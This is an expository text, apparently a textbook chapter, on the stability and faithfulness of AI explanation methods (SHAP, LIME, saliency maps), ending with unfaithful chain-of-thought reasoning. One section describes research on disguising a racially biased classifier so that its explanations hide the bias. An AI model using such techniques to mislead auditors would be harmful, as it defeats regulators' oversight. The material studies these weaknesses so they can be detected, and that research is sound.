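Two explanations of the same decision can differ because the system gave a different output the second time, or because the explanation method drew different random samples. Running the explanation method more times reduces only the variation from its own sampling. If the output itself varies, engineers must first decide whether to explain one output the system produced, the probability of that output, or the whole range of outputs it could have produced.

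### One output, its probability or the whole distribution

The customer-support agent described earlier has a 0.019 chance of denying a refund request at temperature 1. Suppose it denies one, and an engineer wants to know which words in the customer's message led to the denial. The engineer can't find out by deleting a word, running the agent again and comparing the two replies, because the second run would almost certainly end differently even if the deleted word had no effect. Nearly every word would look like the cause. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, reject comparisons of single outputs for this reason.

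The probability of the denial is a steadier target. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, score each token of a prompt by

A = log [ P(response | whole prompt) / P(response | prompt with that token unknown) ]

The lower probability is an average over every token in the vocabulary that could fill the token's place in the prompt, with more weight on those that fit the rest of the prompt. If the denial has probability 0.019 with the word "again" in the message and averages 0.0095 over the replacements, "again" scores log 2, or about 0.69. A negative score means the average replacement would have made the response more likely.

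The calculation involves no sampling, because the researchers feed the model a fixed response and read the probability of each token. Rounding effects on GPUs still shifted these probabilities slightly, so they had to force repeatable arithmetic, which slowed the work. The main drawback is the amount of computation, because each prompt token requires a separate calculation for every possible replacement, and a vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens.

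Someone also has to choose which response to explain. With sampling on, the team ran each prompt 500 times and explained the most frequent response, which may represent little of what the model does. In the Feynman experiment, the most common completion appeared in 78 of 1,000 runs, so an explanation of it would not cover the other 92%.

Other methods explain the whole distribution. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) computes separate attributions for the score of one token, for all the next-token probabilities together, and for the model's confidence, meaning how sharply those probabilities peak. When a small Llama model translated a line of Dante that allows many English phrasings, it divided its probability among several next words. An attribution for one of those words would have covered only one arbitrary phrasing, but the attribution for the whole distribution highlighted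 the Italian phrase that the model was translating. In tests on six models and two sets of texts, the attributions for the distribution and for confidence beat established gradient methods in 10 of 12 comparisons.

These attributions cover one token at a time. For whole answers, Rauba and colleagues use a statistical test:

1. Sample k answers to the original prompt and k answers to a changed prompt.
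2. Convert each answer into a vector that represents its meaning. Measure how similar the original answers are to one another, and how similar they are to the answers from the changed prompt.
3. Compute the gap between these two sets of similarities.
4. Shuffle all 2k answers between the groups many times, and count how often the shuffled groups show a gap at least as large.

If shuffling rarely produces a gap that large, the change to the prompt probably shifted the answers. With k = 20, testing one word takes 40 calls to the model, and each further word takes 20 more. The test can miss effects on rare outcomes: twenty replies from the support agent contain no denial 68% of the time (0.981²⁰), so it would probably miss a word that doubled the chance of a denial. Scoring the probability directly suits a rare harmful output that engineers can already name, while the test is better for finding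 effects that nobody has thought of.

### Five choices behind a set of credits

Even for a fixed output, the credit each feature receives depends on how the analyst frames the question. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) asks analysts to state five choices: which model score they are explaining, what they hold fixed, which output they are explaining, how the model generates it, and which features can receive credit.

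Two explanations of the same output can differ and both be correct, because they answer different questions. In Nguyen's example, a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir", and the analyst wants to explain "noir". If the model's earlier words, which are part of its input, can receive credit, most of it goes to "Le chien est", which makes an adjective likely. If the analyst holds those words fixed and gives credit only to the prompt, most of it goes to "black".

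Nguyen measured the effect on 120 factual questions, using integrated gradients and an open model. The model's generated words received 29% of the credit, the question received 25%, and the developer's standing instructions and formatting tokens received the rest. Holding the generated words fixed also changed how the prompt tokens ranked by credit, with a rank correlation of 0.63 between the old and new rankings.

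The choice of score mattered about as much. Nguyen explained the same token through its raw score, its probability and the logarithm of its probability, and the rank correlations between the resulting orders ranged from 0.47 to 0.62. Unlike a token's raw score, its probability also depends on the scores of all the other candidates. A prompt word that raises every candidate's score by the same amount therefore gets credit when the raw score is explained, but none when the probability is explained.

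Random sampling did not cause these differences, so rerunning the explanation would not reveal them. Suppose a model's summary of a medical record contains an invented allergy, and an attribution mostly credits the words just before it in the summary. An engineer may wrongly conclude that the record had no influence, when the attribution only shows which words helped predict the next one. Nguyen calls this mistake the self-attribution fallacy. To find a misleading passage in the record, the engineer has to hold the summary's earlier words fixed and assign credit only to the record. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting such assumptions alongside the credits.

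### Credits that do not add up

Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, showed that random outputs can stop Shapley credits from summing to the total they are meant to divide. They gave a language model lists of symptoms and asked for the likely disease, treating each symptom as a feature. They scored each coalition, or subset of the symptoms, by how close in meaning the model's answer to it was to the model's answer to the full list.

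In the Shapley calculation, the value of each intermediate coalition is added to some features' credits and subtracted from others, so it cancels when the analyst sums the credits. If the analyst samples that value again each time it is used, the added and subtracted values can differ and leave a remainder.

The collision alarm shows how this happens. Its probability rose from 0.10 with neither reading to 0.90 with both, and the radar received 0.30 of the rise and the camera 0.50. Suppose a hosted language model, whose answers vary, now estimates the probability. The radar-only value stays at 0.30, but the camera-only value comes back as 0.40 when the analyst computes the radar's credit and as 0.50 when the analyst computes the camera's:

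- radar: [(0.30 − 0.10) + (0.90 − 0.40)] / 2 = 0.35
- camera: [(0.50 − 0.10) + (0.90 − 0.30)] / 2 = 0.50

The credits sum to 0.85, but the probability rose by only 0.80. Neither sensor earned the extra 0.05.

Naudot and colleagues proved that storing each coalition's result and reusing it restores the sum. If the analyst stores 0.40 as the camera-only value, the radar gets 0.35 and the camera 0.45, which sum to 0.80. Storing 0.50 gives 0.30 and 0.50, which also sum to 0.80. The correct total therefore does not show whether the stored draw was typical. The researchers warn that stored results can make the system look "less stochastic" than it is in use, but storage does reduce the number of calls, from 10,240 to 1,024 for ten features.

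Noise in the stored values carries over into the credits. If each call varies with a standard deviation of 0.10, so does the radar's credit, because it combines four values, each with a weight of one half, and √(4 × 0.05²) = 0.10. A credit of 0.30 could easily come out as 0.20 or 0.40. An irrelevant third sensor would also usually receive some credit, because the draws with and without it would differ by chance.

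Averaging 100 calls for each value reduces the standard deviation of the credit to 0.01. This takes 400 calls for two sensors and 102,400 for ten. Naudot and colleagues note that averaging alone does not make the credits add up, because each new average differs slightly from the last. An analyst who stores the averages gets a correct sum and less noise.

The step that scores the answers can add instability. *MaxShapley* (2025) tested a language model as the judge of answers and found that two answers with the same meaning to a human reader received average scores of 0.3 and 1.0. Scores for an identical answer hardly varied, so rescoring the same answer would not have exposed the problem. *MaxShapley* proposes having a model score how well each source supports each point in the answer, then computing all the credits from those scores by arithmetic. This avoids judging whole answers repeatedly,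 but the credits still depend on the model's scores for each point.

### One loan refusal, several explanations

Explanations can change even when the model and its prediction do not. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, call this explanation multiplicity. By their definition, a case has it when there is at least a set probability that two runs of the same method give explanations that differ by more than a set threshold.

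SHAP fills in missing features with values from background rows, usually a random sample of the training data. The researchers used 100 rows, a common number in SHAP's tutorials, and set separate random seeds for training the model and choosing the rows. They could then measure the variation caused by the explanation method by changing only the row seed, and the variation caused by the model by retraining it with the explanation settings fixed. Five runs of each kind gave ten pairs of explanations to compare for every case.

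The study covered four sets of records: 988 German loan applications, 392 diabetes tests, 45,960 incomes from Virginia and 45,000 borrowers who might fall behind on payments. It used five types of model, including decision trees and neural networks.

In one case, a neural network rated a German applicant a bad credit risk with probability 0.94. One run of SHAP gave the top three reasons as the size of the loan, existing credits and the loan's duration. Another gave savings, checking account and credit history. The model, the application and the refusal were the same. No two of the five runs produced the same top three:

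| Feature | Median credit | Range of credits | Range of ranks | Runs in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1 to 4 | 3 of 5 |
| Checking account | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1 to 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Loan amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1 to 6 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3 to 11 | 3 of 5 |
| Loan duration | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2 to 5 | 2 of 5 |
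| Existing credits | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2 to 11 | 1 of 5 |

This applicant is an extreme case. For the median German applicant, three features reached the top three in at least four of the five runs. Across all applicants, with the same type of network, the top three features differed in 28% of pairs of runs. The figure was 30% for the diabetes tests, 24% for the incomes and 49% for the 45,000 borrowers. For several types of model, explanations of confident predictions about the borrowers varied at least as much as explanations of uncertain ones.

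The researchers also measured the overall distance between the lists of credits from two runs. For almost every pair of runs, this distance was no greater than the distance between two random divisions of a fixed total. That reference is lenient, and the measure hides changes of order, because two features with credits of 0.050 and 0.055 can swap places when each credit moves very little.

Many changes in third place can fairly be called harmless, since the features are nearly tied and the mistake lies in ranking them. Near ties do not explain the results for the 45,000 borrowers, where the leading feature differed between two runs in 43% of pairs, or for the refused applicant's existing credits, whose share ranged from 0.004 to 0.084. Even a swap between nearly tied features can matter to someone who receives only a list of three reasons and acts on it.

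Retraining caused more disagreement than the choice of background rows on the two small datasets, and less on the two large ones. A lender with 988 records therefore cannot expect to remove most of the variation by improving only the explanation method.

### What the remedies stabilise and what they cost

Fixing the random seed takes almost no effort and lets an auditor regenerate the exact explanation that an applicant received. But for the refused German applicant, a fixed seed would only select one of five different lists. A lender could also try several seeds and keep the list that omits a feature it would rather not disclose.

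A larger sample of background rows reduces the variation. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) found that larger samples gave more stable credits and rankings, and recommended using as many rows as possible. For the 45,000 borrowers, Hwang and colleagues found that increasing the sample from 100 rows to 1,600 cut the share of pairs with different top threes from 49% to 19%.

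Explaining 9,000 borrowers with 100 background rows took about 24 hours on one GPU, or about ten seconds each. If the time grows in proportion to the rows, 1,600 rows would take about two and a half minutes per borrower and 16 days in total. Using all 36,000 training rows would take about an hour per borrower, which a lender could hardly do for everyone but could do for someone who appeals. With ten features, the calculation can also cover all 1,024 feature subsets, which leaves no random step. With 16 features there are 65,536 subsets, and SHAP has to sample them. On the German loans, the top three features for neural networks differed in 9–13% of pairs even with every training row in the background.

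Averaging four times as many runs halves the random error. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) tested sampled Shapley values in a random game small enough for the researchers to compute the true credits. With 128 random orders, the average error was below 0.03 and the rank correlation with the true credits was above 0.89.

Averaging explanations over retrained models helps a scientist who wants to know which features matter in the data, but it is less useful to a refused applicant, because only one of those models made the decision. In *RoSHAP*, Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) created data with 1,000 features, only ten of which were related to the outcome. SHAP values from a single model put four of the related features in the top ten and gave the strongest one little or no credit. Combining the SHAP values from ten refitted models put eight in the top ten. A thousand refits did no better on that count,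 but raised the lowest-ranked related feature from 317th place to 85th.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that averaging cannot remove this tension when features carry nearly the same information. Suppose income and debt-to-income ratio predict default equally well. One training run may produce a model that relies mostly on income, and another a model that relies mostly on the ratio. A ranking that stays the same for both must be wrong about one model or leave the two features tied. The researchers found that averaging at least 25 models reduced the rate of reversals to below 1%, but only because averaging leaves such features tied. More computing cannot produce a full, stable ranking that is faithful to both models.

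How much explanations change between runs also depends on the type of model. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compared 190 pairs of training runs for each type. The average overlap between the two runs' top five features was 0.80 and 0.76 for two kinds of tree ensemble, but 0.38 for a neural network, where 1 means identical sets.

Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting a range for each credit, which keeps the uncertainty visible. Five runs take five times the computing of one and are still a coarse test, because a feature that ranks in the top three in half of all runs will appear there in at least four of five runs 19% of the time. Separate ranges can also mislead, as *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) points out. If income's credit runs from 0.03 to 0.06 and savings' from 0.02 to 0.05, the ranges overlap, yet income may have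 been ahead by 0.01 in every run. Analysts can avoid this by comparing the two features within each run and reporting how often their order changed.

Credits that vary little between runs can still be inaccurate. Hwang and colleagues also tried K-Means, which replaces the random background rows with 100 representative rows that summarise the training data. Repeated runs then agreed closely, but for a decision tree on the 45,000 borrowers, the top three features differed from those computed with all the training rows in 89% of comparisons, against 6% for randomly chosen rows. The summary rows had changed what SHAP compared each borrower with, and rerunning it with the same method would not have revealed this.

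## Whether a post-hoc explanation is true of the model

Step 3 of the argument for explanations was that an explanation shows why an output arose. Rerunning the method cannot show whether this is true, because an explanation can be stable and still inaccurate, as Hwang and colleagues found with summary rows. Step 3 requires explanations to be faithful. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines faithfulness as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input.

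### Faithful, plausible, stable and correct

People easily mistake plausibility, stability and correctness for faithfulness. An explanation is plausible if it gives the reasons a knowledgeable person would expect, and stable if a rerun gives the same result. Correctness is a property of the decision, which can be right or wrong about the world whatever the model's reasons were.

The wolf classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues trained shows that an explanation can have one of these properties and lack another. Suppose it mislabels a husky on snow as a wolf. A map that marks the snow is faithful, because the snow produced the answer, but implausible as a way to recognise a wolf. A map that marks the ears and muzzle is plausible but unfaithful. A map that marked the centre of every photograph would be perfectly stable but contain no information about the classifier.

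Anyone can see that snow is irrelevant, so an explanation that highlights it exposes the fault. A wrong decision is harder to catch when its faithful explanation also sounds sensible. Suppose a network wrongly rates a patient ready to come off a ventilator, and a faithful list of credits has breathing rate and blood pressure at the top. A clinician would look at the same factors, so the list gives no hint that the network weighed them badly or that the patient has a condition no input records.

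A strange-looking explanation may mean that the model relies on strange features or that the method has misdescribed the model, and researchers cannot tell which from the explanation alone. They therefore need tests that do not depend on whether the explanation looks right. The reasons a language model gives for its own answers raise the same problem but need different tests.

### Heat maps that survive random weights

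For some years researchers judged heat maps largely by eye. If a map outlined the bird in a photograph, the network seemed to have recognised the bird. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that an edge detector, a simple routine that traces outlines without any trained model, produces strikingly similar pictures.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" proposes a test that works even when nobody knows the right explanation. The test computes the saliency map for a trained network, replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, and computes the map again. Randomising the weights erases what the network learned, so a map that hardly changes cannot have depended on it. The paper randomises an image network's weights in 17 stages, from the output end back to the input.

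Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed when the team randomised parts of the network, as they should. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, gave the same picture however much of the network they randomised, as did its combination with Grad-CAM.

With integrated gradients, the bird was still visible after several stages of randomization, but the ranking of the pixels by signed credit lost its correlation with the original ranking almost as soon as the top layers became random. The method multiplies each pixel's accumulated gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline. The shape of the input therefore shows through even when the gradients are meaningless, and a person looking at the picture would notice nothing wrong.

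The team's other test scrambled the training labels. A network can memorise random labels, reaching over 95% accuracy on the training images while doing no better than chance on new ones. In such a network, guided backpropagation still assigned positive relevance to most of a handwritten digit. By the same reasoning, if a map of a CT scan stayed the same after retraining the model on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map could not explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

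Later work has largely confirmed these experiments, now eight years old, but narrowed their scope. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) found the same fault in another method, layer-wise relevance propagation, whose maps still showed the bird after several blocks were randomised, and proposed a correction that removed much of the fault. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it tested that leaves the gradients unmodified reacts to random weights. By 2025 the check had become routine. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applies it to the maps of a new vision model and reports low similarity between the maps before and after randomisation, as desired.

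Passing the check is weak evidence of faithfulness. A method that coloured pixels with arbitrary numbers computed from the weights would pass easily. The 2021 retest also suggests that random weights may make a network's output less smooth and its gradients noisier, so a map could change for that reason alone. The check can still rule methods out, and it has ruled out some widely used ones.

### A biased classifier with harmless explanations

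Randomisation tests suit a developer who wants to know how a model works. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) considers a developer who wants to hide this, such as a lender that must let a regulator query its model before approval.

"Fooling LIME and SHAP" uses records of 6,172 defendants from Broward County, Florida, which journalists had collected to study COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending. The paper starts with a classifier that rated every African American defendant high risk and everyone else low risk, then modifies it so that its explanations would look harmless. LIME then ranked an invented feature unrelated to race first for every defendant held back from training. For one defendant, the weight on race went from −0.42 to 0 and the weight on the invented feature from 0 to 0.42. Under SHAP, race no longer ranked first for 84% of defendants.

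The disguised classifier designed to fool LIME made the same decisions as the openly biased one in every case, but the version designed to fool SHAP matched it for only 91% of defendants, and for 75% and 80% of cases in two other datasets. When the disguise used two invented features instead of one, race dropped from first place in SHAP's ranking of features for only 67% of defendants.

Both methods are vulnerable because they explain a model using its outputs on altered records. Many of these records resemble no real person's, and a model can behave differently on them than on real ones. An honest developer would not exploit this, so the result matters less for debugging than for regulation. But even an honestly built model may give odd outputs on impossible records, because it was not trained on them.

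A regulator could have caught this classifier without any explanation method by counting its real decisions by race. The count would have shown that it rated all the African American defendants high risk and nobody else. Slack and colleagues concluded that existing explanation methods of this kind are not sufficient to establish whether a classifier discriminates. Researchers have since looked for defences, such as *SHLIME* (2025), but a classifier could still hide discrimination in ways that a given defence does not cover.

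### Methods that contradict one another

Explanation methods can also disagree when nobody has tried to manipulate their results. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial firms. Of the 25, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results conflicted. Nearly all thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable, so they compared the top features, their order and their signs.

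The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. They ran the sampling methods until further samples made little difference, so the run-to-run variation described in the previous section does not explain the conflicts. For a neural network that used seven facts about each defendant, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings of those facts for several defendants. For a classifier of news articles, most pairs placed fewer than a tenth of the top eleven words in the same position. For photographs, LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 on image patches. But integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image, had a pixel-by-pixel correlation of 0.001.

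Some of these conflicts are harmless. For example, if a model computes 3a + b, with a = 1 and b = 5, the gradient is 3 for a and 1 for b, so a ranks first. Multiplying each gradient by its input, another common method, gives 3 for a and 5 for b, so b ranks first. Both results are exact, but the first measures how fast the output changes with each input, while the second measures how much each input adds to the total. The formula is short enough for anyone to see why the rankings differ, but a data scientist applying both methods to a neural network sees only two conflicting lists.

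Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations of the same prediction and asked how they chose between them. The most common reason was the theory behind a method or its publication date (33%), followed by a better match with the person's intuition (32%) and the suitability of LIME and SHAP for tabular data (23%). Participants chose SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it, and gradient times input in 7% of those that involved it.

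None of these reasons is evidence about the model, and choosing by intuition can do harm because it favours explanations that seem plausible, whether or not they are faithful. One interviewee had seen an explanation in which bankruptcy counted towards a loan refusal and another in which it counted against refusal, and would trust the prediction only under the first. The second explanation was a good reason to be suspicious of the model if it was faithful, but no reason to doubt the prediction if it was not. Of the 14 participants who had met such conflicts at work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and two proposed to measure which explanation was more faithful.

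Another response is to train models so that explanation methods agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) lets developers control the amount of disagreement during training. This spares users from choosing between conflicting explanations, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. The paper also recommends treating explanations as one signal among several, alongside debugging and validation.

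### Why measures of faithfulness disagree

Two of the fourteen proposed measuring faithfulness, but the measures conflict too. Shanklin and colleagues show this with a small example. A model gives a case a score of 20 when four features, here called A to D, are all present. Removing A alone lowers the score by 12, B by 3, C by 2 and D by 1. The score is 1 with only A and B present, 7 with only B and C, 6 with only C and D, and 5 with only A and D.

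Three explanations compete, and each names the two features with the highest credits as the important ones. Three published measures each prefer a different explanation:

| Credits for A, B, C, D | Top two | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | A, B | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | B, C | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
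| 2, 1, 4, 3 | C, D | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Infidelity is the average squared difference between the credit given to each feature and the fall in the score when that feature is removed. Sufficiency is the fall in the score when only the top two features are kept, and comprehensiveness is the fall when those two are removed. The values in every cell are calculated correctly.

Shanklin and colleagues rebuilt eight published measures in a common form and found that each depends on three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the real one, which model responses count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They argue that the measures test different claims, rather than measuring the same quantity more or less well, because a list of credits can be read in several ways. "A and B matter most" could mean that the score would collapse without them, that they would support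 the score on their own, or that their credits predict the effect of removing each one. In the example, the first list perfectly predicts the effects of single removals, but A and B alone support almost none of the score.

Nobody can therefore judge whether an explanation is faithful until someone has said what it claims, and the researchers argue that its use should determine what it claims. Their case study is the notice in which American lenders must give the "principal reasons" for refusing an applicant. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons by Shapley value. Suppose a short credit history and heavy credit use together raise the risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone, while late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley rule assigns 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice with room for two reasons would list late payments and inquiries.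 Yet correcting either the short history or the heavy credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed reason. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the notice would not prompt the applicant to check it.

Ranking reasons by the effect of correcting each one is also incomplete. If a model applies a penalty when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking counts neither factor as a reason. The case study gives clearer guidance on which applicant to use for comparison. A notice explains why the lender refused an application that it might have approved, so the natural reference is an applicant who only just qualified. The bank's illustration instead used a much more favourable profile.

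The analysis explains persuasively why the measures conflict, but it covers only credits and lists of selected features. It also checks an explanation only against the model's outputs, so an explanation could pass and still misdescribe the computation inside the network. Most of the measures also delete or replace features, so they depend on how the model responds to unnatural inputs, the same weakness that Slack and colleagues exploited.

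### Credits are poor forecasts

Many users take a positive credit to mean that raising the feature will raise the output, and a credit of zero to mean that the feature makes no difference. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques et al., 2022) proves that neither inference is safe for methods that are complete and linear, as SHAP and integrated gradients are. A method is complete if its credits sum to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's credit depends only on its own function.

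A model with one feature is enough to show the problem. Let f(x) = x² − x, let the case be x = 1, and let the baseline values lie evenly between −1.5 and 1.5. Over the baseline, x² averages 0.75 and x averages 0, so the average output is 0.75. The output at x = 1 is 0. There is only one feature, so completeness assigns it the whole difference:

credit = f(1) − average of f = 0 − 0.75 = −0.75

But the slope of f is 2x − 1, which is +1 at x = 1. Raising x to 1.1 raises the output to 0.11, and lowering it to 0.5 lowers the output to −0.25. The negative credit correctly reflects that this output is 0.75 below average, but an applicant who read it as advice to reduce x would make the score worse.

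This error is common in similar models. For models of the form ax² − x with the same baseline, the credit has the wrong sign whenever a lies between 0.5 and 4. If a is drawn from a standard normal distribution, that happens about 31% of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the sign is wrong at least a quarter of the time for a wider family of such models.

Their main theorem is more general and rests on two assumptions. First, the feature must have room to vary around the case, and at least part of the baseline, such as a single distant training record or an all-black image, must lie outside that neighbourhood. Second, the class of models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the case with straight-line pieces elsewhere, as ordinary neural networks can. Then, for any behaviour near the case and any amount of credit for the feature, some model in the class has both. Income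 can therefore get the same credit in a model whose output rises with income near an applicant and in one whose output falls.

Suppose someone tries to tell the two apart from the credit alone. Let the sensitivity be the worst-case chance of recognising a falling model, and the specificity the worst-case chance of recognising a rising one. The theorem gives

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

and tossing a coin already achieves equality. The proof that Caraker and colleagues gave concerned rankings that must hold across retrained models. This one applies to a single fixed model, so averaging over training runs does not avoid it.

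The theorem covers every model in the class, including contrived ones, so the methods might do better on trained networks. The team tested this on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. For 20 test cases per dataset, they moved each feature up and down by as much as a tenth of its range, recorded how the output changed, and checked whether the credits would have predicted the change. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which look only near the case, did much better on some of the tabular datasets but no better than chance on the images. All the methods give the right answer for a linear model, but few people need them for one.

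The remedy is to test whether a feature matters near a case by changing the feature and running the model. The safety engineer who misjudged a camera failure from its Shapley credit could have got the true answer this way from one run. Suppose another engineer wants to know whether a 5% change in one feature can move the output by more than 1%, and the output never changes faster than the input. By the team's formula, five runs at random points would detect such an effect over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed rises steeply with the number of features that change together, reaching about 20,000 for ten features.

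### A simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere

Some explanations imitate the whole model, such as a short list of rules that summarises a neural network. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) proves that if such an explanation's complexity is lower than the model's by more than a fixed constant, the two give different outputs on at least one input. Complexity here means the length of the shortest computer program that computes a function.

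If the simpler explanation matched the model on every input, the short program that computes the explanation would also compute the model. The model's shortest program could then be no longer than that one, which contradicts the assumption that the explanation is simpler than the model.

The theorem guarantees only that the explanation and the model disagree on at least one input, not how often they disagree. For black-and-white images of ten by ten pixels, an explanation that was wrong on one image in 10³⁰ would satisfy it. The theorem also concerns the complexity of the function the network computes, which the number of weights may not reflect. A network with a million weights might have learned exactly the two-second rule of a collision alarm, and a one-line explanation would then be perfect. No program can compute this kind of complexity for every function, so nobody can check in general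 how complex a given network is.

Local methods such as LIME have an easier task because each explanation has to fit the model only near one case. Rao shows that their error, averaged over cases, is no greater than that of a global explanation of the same complexity. This does not help a certifier who needs a claim about the whole range of use. A summary that matches a pedestrian detector on 99.9% of frames may differ from it on the unusual ones, such as a person lying in the road, and Rao's theorem does not help find them.

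### The case for interpretable models

These results support an argument against explaining opaque models at all when the stakes are high. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made it in 2019, in a paper that urges developers to stop explaining black-box models and to use interpretable ones. It can be set out in five steps:

1. A post-hoc explanation is an approximation of the model's computation.
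2. The approximation must be wrong in places. If it never were, people could use it and discard the original.
3. Someone who relies on the explanation of a particular decision cannot tell whether this is one of those places.
4. For many high-stakes decisions, an interpretable model is about as accurate as an opaque one.
5. So for those decisions, developers should use the interpretable model.

The first premise applies best to LIME and rule summaries. A gradient is an exact property of the network, though it describes only how the output responds to small changes in the input. A counterfactual is also exact, because anyone can run the model on the changed application and confirm that the outcome changes. Rao's theorem supports the second premise for explanations much simpler than the model. Formal explanations, which come with a proof, are an exception within a stated range.

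The third premise is true for someone who has only the explanation, such as a refused applicant. An engineer who can query the model can test the explanation on similar inputs, though this takes the number of queries that Bilodeau and colleagues calculated. In criminal justice and lending, the people who most need the explanation usually cannot query the model.

The argument depends most on its fourth premise, and the evidence for that premise is good where the data are tables of meaningful facts. Krishna and colleagues trained four types of model. On the defendants' records, logistic regression, a simple weighted sum, scored 84% on unseen cases, the same as a neural network and slightly better than two large collections of decision trees. On German loan applications it scored 74%, against 70% for the neural network and 69% and 75% for the trees. The loan differences mean little because there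 were only 200 test applications, but nothing suggests that opacity improved accuracy. These results do not fit DARPA's "notional" graph, in which accuracy falls as explainability rises.

Critics reply that some tasks have no accurate interpretable model. Nobody has written a short decision list that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, while a fairly small neural network of 2015 design puts about 70% of them in the right category at the first attempt. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* is one attempt to narrow the gap by building a vision model that people can interpret patch by patch, but knowing which patches counted is still some way from understanding how the network turned their pixels into a score. For a pedestrian detector, the practical choice is between an opaque model with other safeguards and no detector, so the fourth premise fails and the conclusion does not follow.

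Another reply is that an approximate explanation can still help find real faults. The explanations of the newsgroup classifier were approximate, but they led to a repair that made it more accurate on fresh web pages. That test showed the repair worked, whether or not every explanation was faithful. A false reassurance may do much more harm than a false lead, which wastes an hour of a developer's testing, because nobody goes on to test anything. This reply therefore supports using post-hoc methods to look for faults, but Rudin's objection still applies when someone uses an explanation to justify a decision or to show that a model has no fault.

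An interpretable model is not automatically fair or correct. Slack and colleagues cite legal scholarship showing that bias is hard to detect even in a completely transparent model, because harmless-looking variables can be correlated with race. For example, anyone can see that a scoring formula subtracts points for certain postcodes, but detecting bias also requires finding out who lives there. The formula does establish what the model does, so people can go on to debate whether the model should do it.

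A developer who chooses an opaque model for lending, bail or similar decisions should have to show that it is meaningfully more accurate than an interpretable one. For images, sound and free text, Rudin's argument is a reason to distrust post-hoc explanations, but it doesn't provide an interpretable model to use instead.

### What survives of the third step

Post-hoc methods can show how an output compares with the outputs for certain altered inputs, or how fast it changes near the real input. They do not show why the output arose in the full sense that step 3 suggests. Step 3 holds in this reduced form if the method responds to the model's learned weights, the reader knows which comparison the method makes, and nobody has built the model to produce misleading explanations.

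Firm evidence that an explanation is true of the model comes from running the model. If a heat map for a pedestrian detector marks the kerb more strongly than the pedestrian, a tester can edit the kerb out of 500 recorded frames, run the detector on both versions, and count how many pedestrians it misses in each. Many more misses without the kerb would establish that the detector wrongly depends on the kerb, which the map only suggested. A map that marked the pedestrian instead would not rule out this fault, because the map covers one frame, its method may poorly predict what happens when the scene changes, and the detector could still depend on the kerb in the next frame.

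## Stated reasons and internal evidence in language models

Attributions, heat maps and counterfactuals come from a procedure that someone runs on a model. A language model can also write reasons for its own answers, which researchers call stated reasoning or chain of thought. Anyone can read this text, but it may not be faithful to what the model computed. Researchers can also look for evidence inside the network through mechanistic interpretability, the study of which internal parts produce a behaviour.

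### Cause, by-product or later justification

Any reasoning that a language model writes becomes part of the input for its answer. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, split the process into two stages:

P(A, R | Q) = P(R | Q) × P(A | Q, R)

Here Q is the question, R the reasoning and A the answer. The last factor allows the reasoning to affect the answer but does not guarantee that it does.

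Suppose the customer-support agent writes that an order arrived 40 days ago and that the refund limit is 30 days, then denies the refund. The sentence may be a cause of the denial. If so, the agent worked out the comparison by writing it down, and it would grant the refund if an engineer changed 40 to 20 in the text and let it continue.

The network may instead have compared the dates internally before it wrote the sentence, and both the sentence and the denial followed from that comparison. In that case, the sentence gives the true reason, but editing it would not change the decision.

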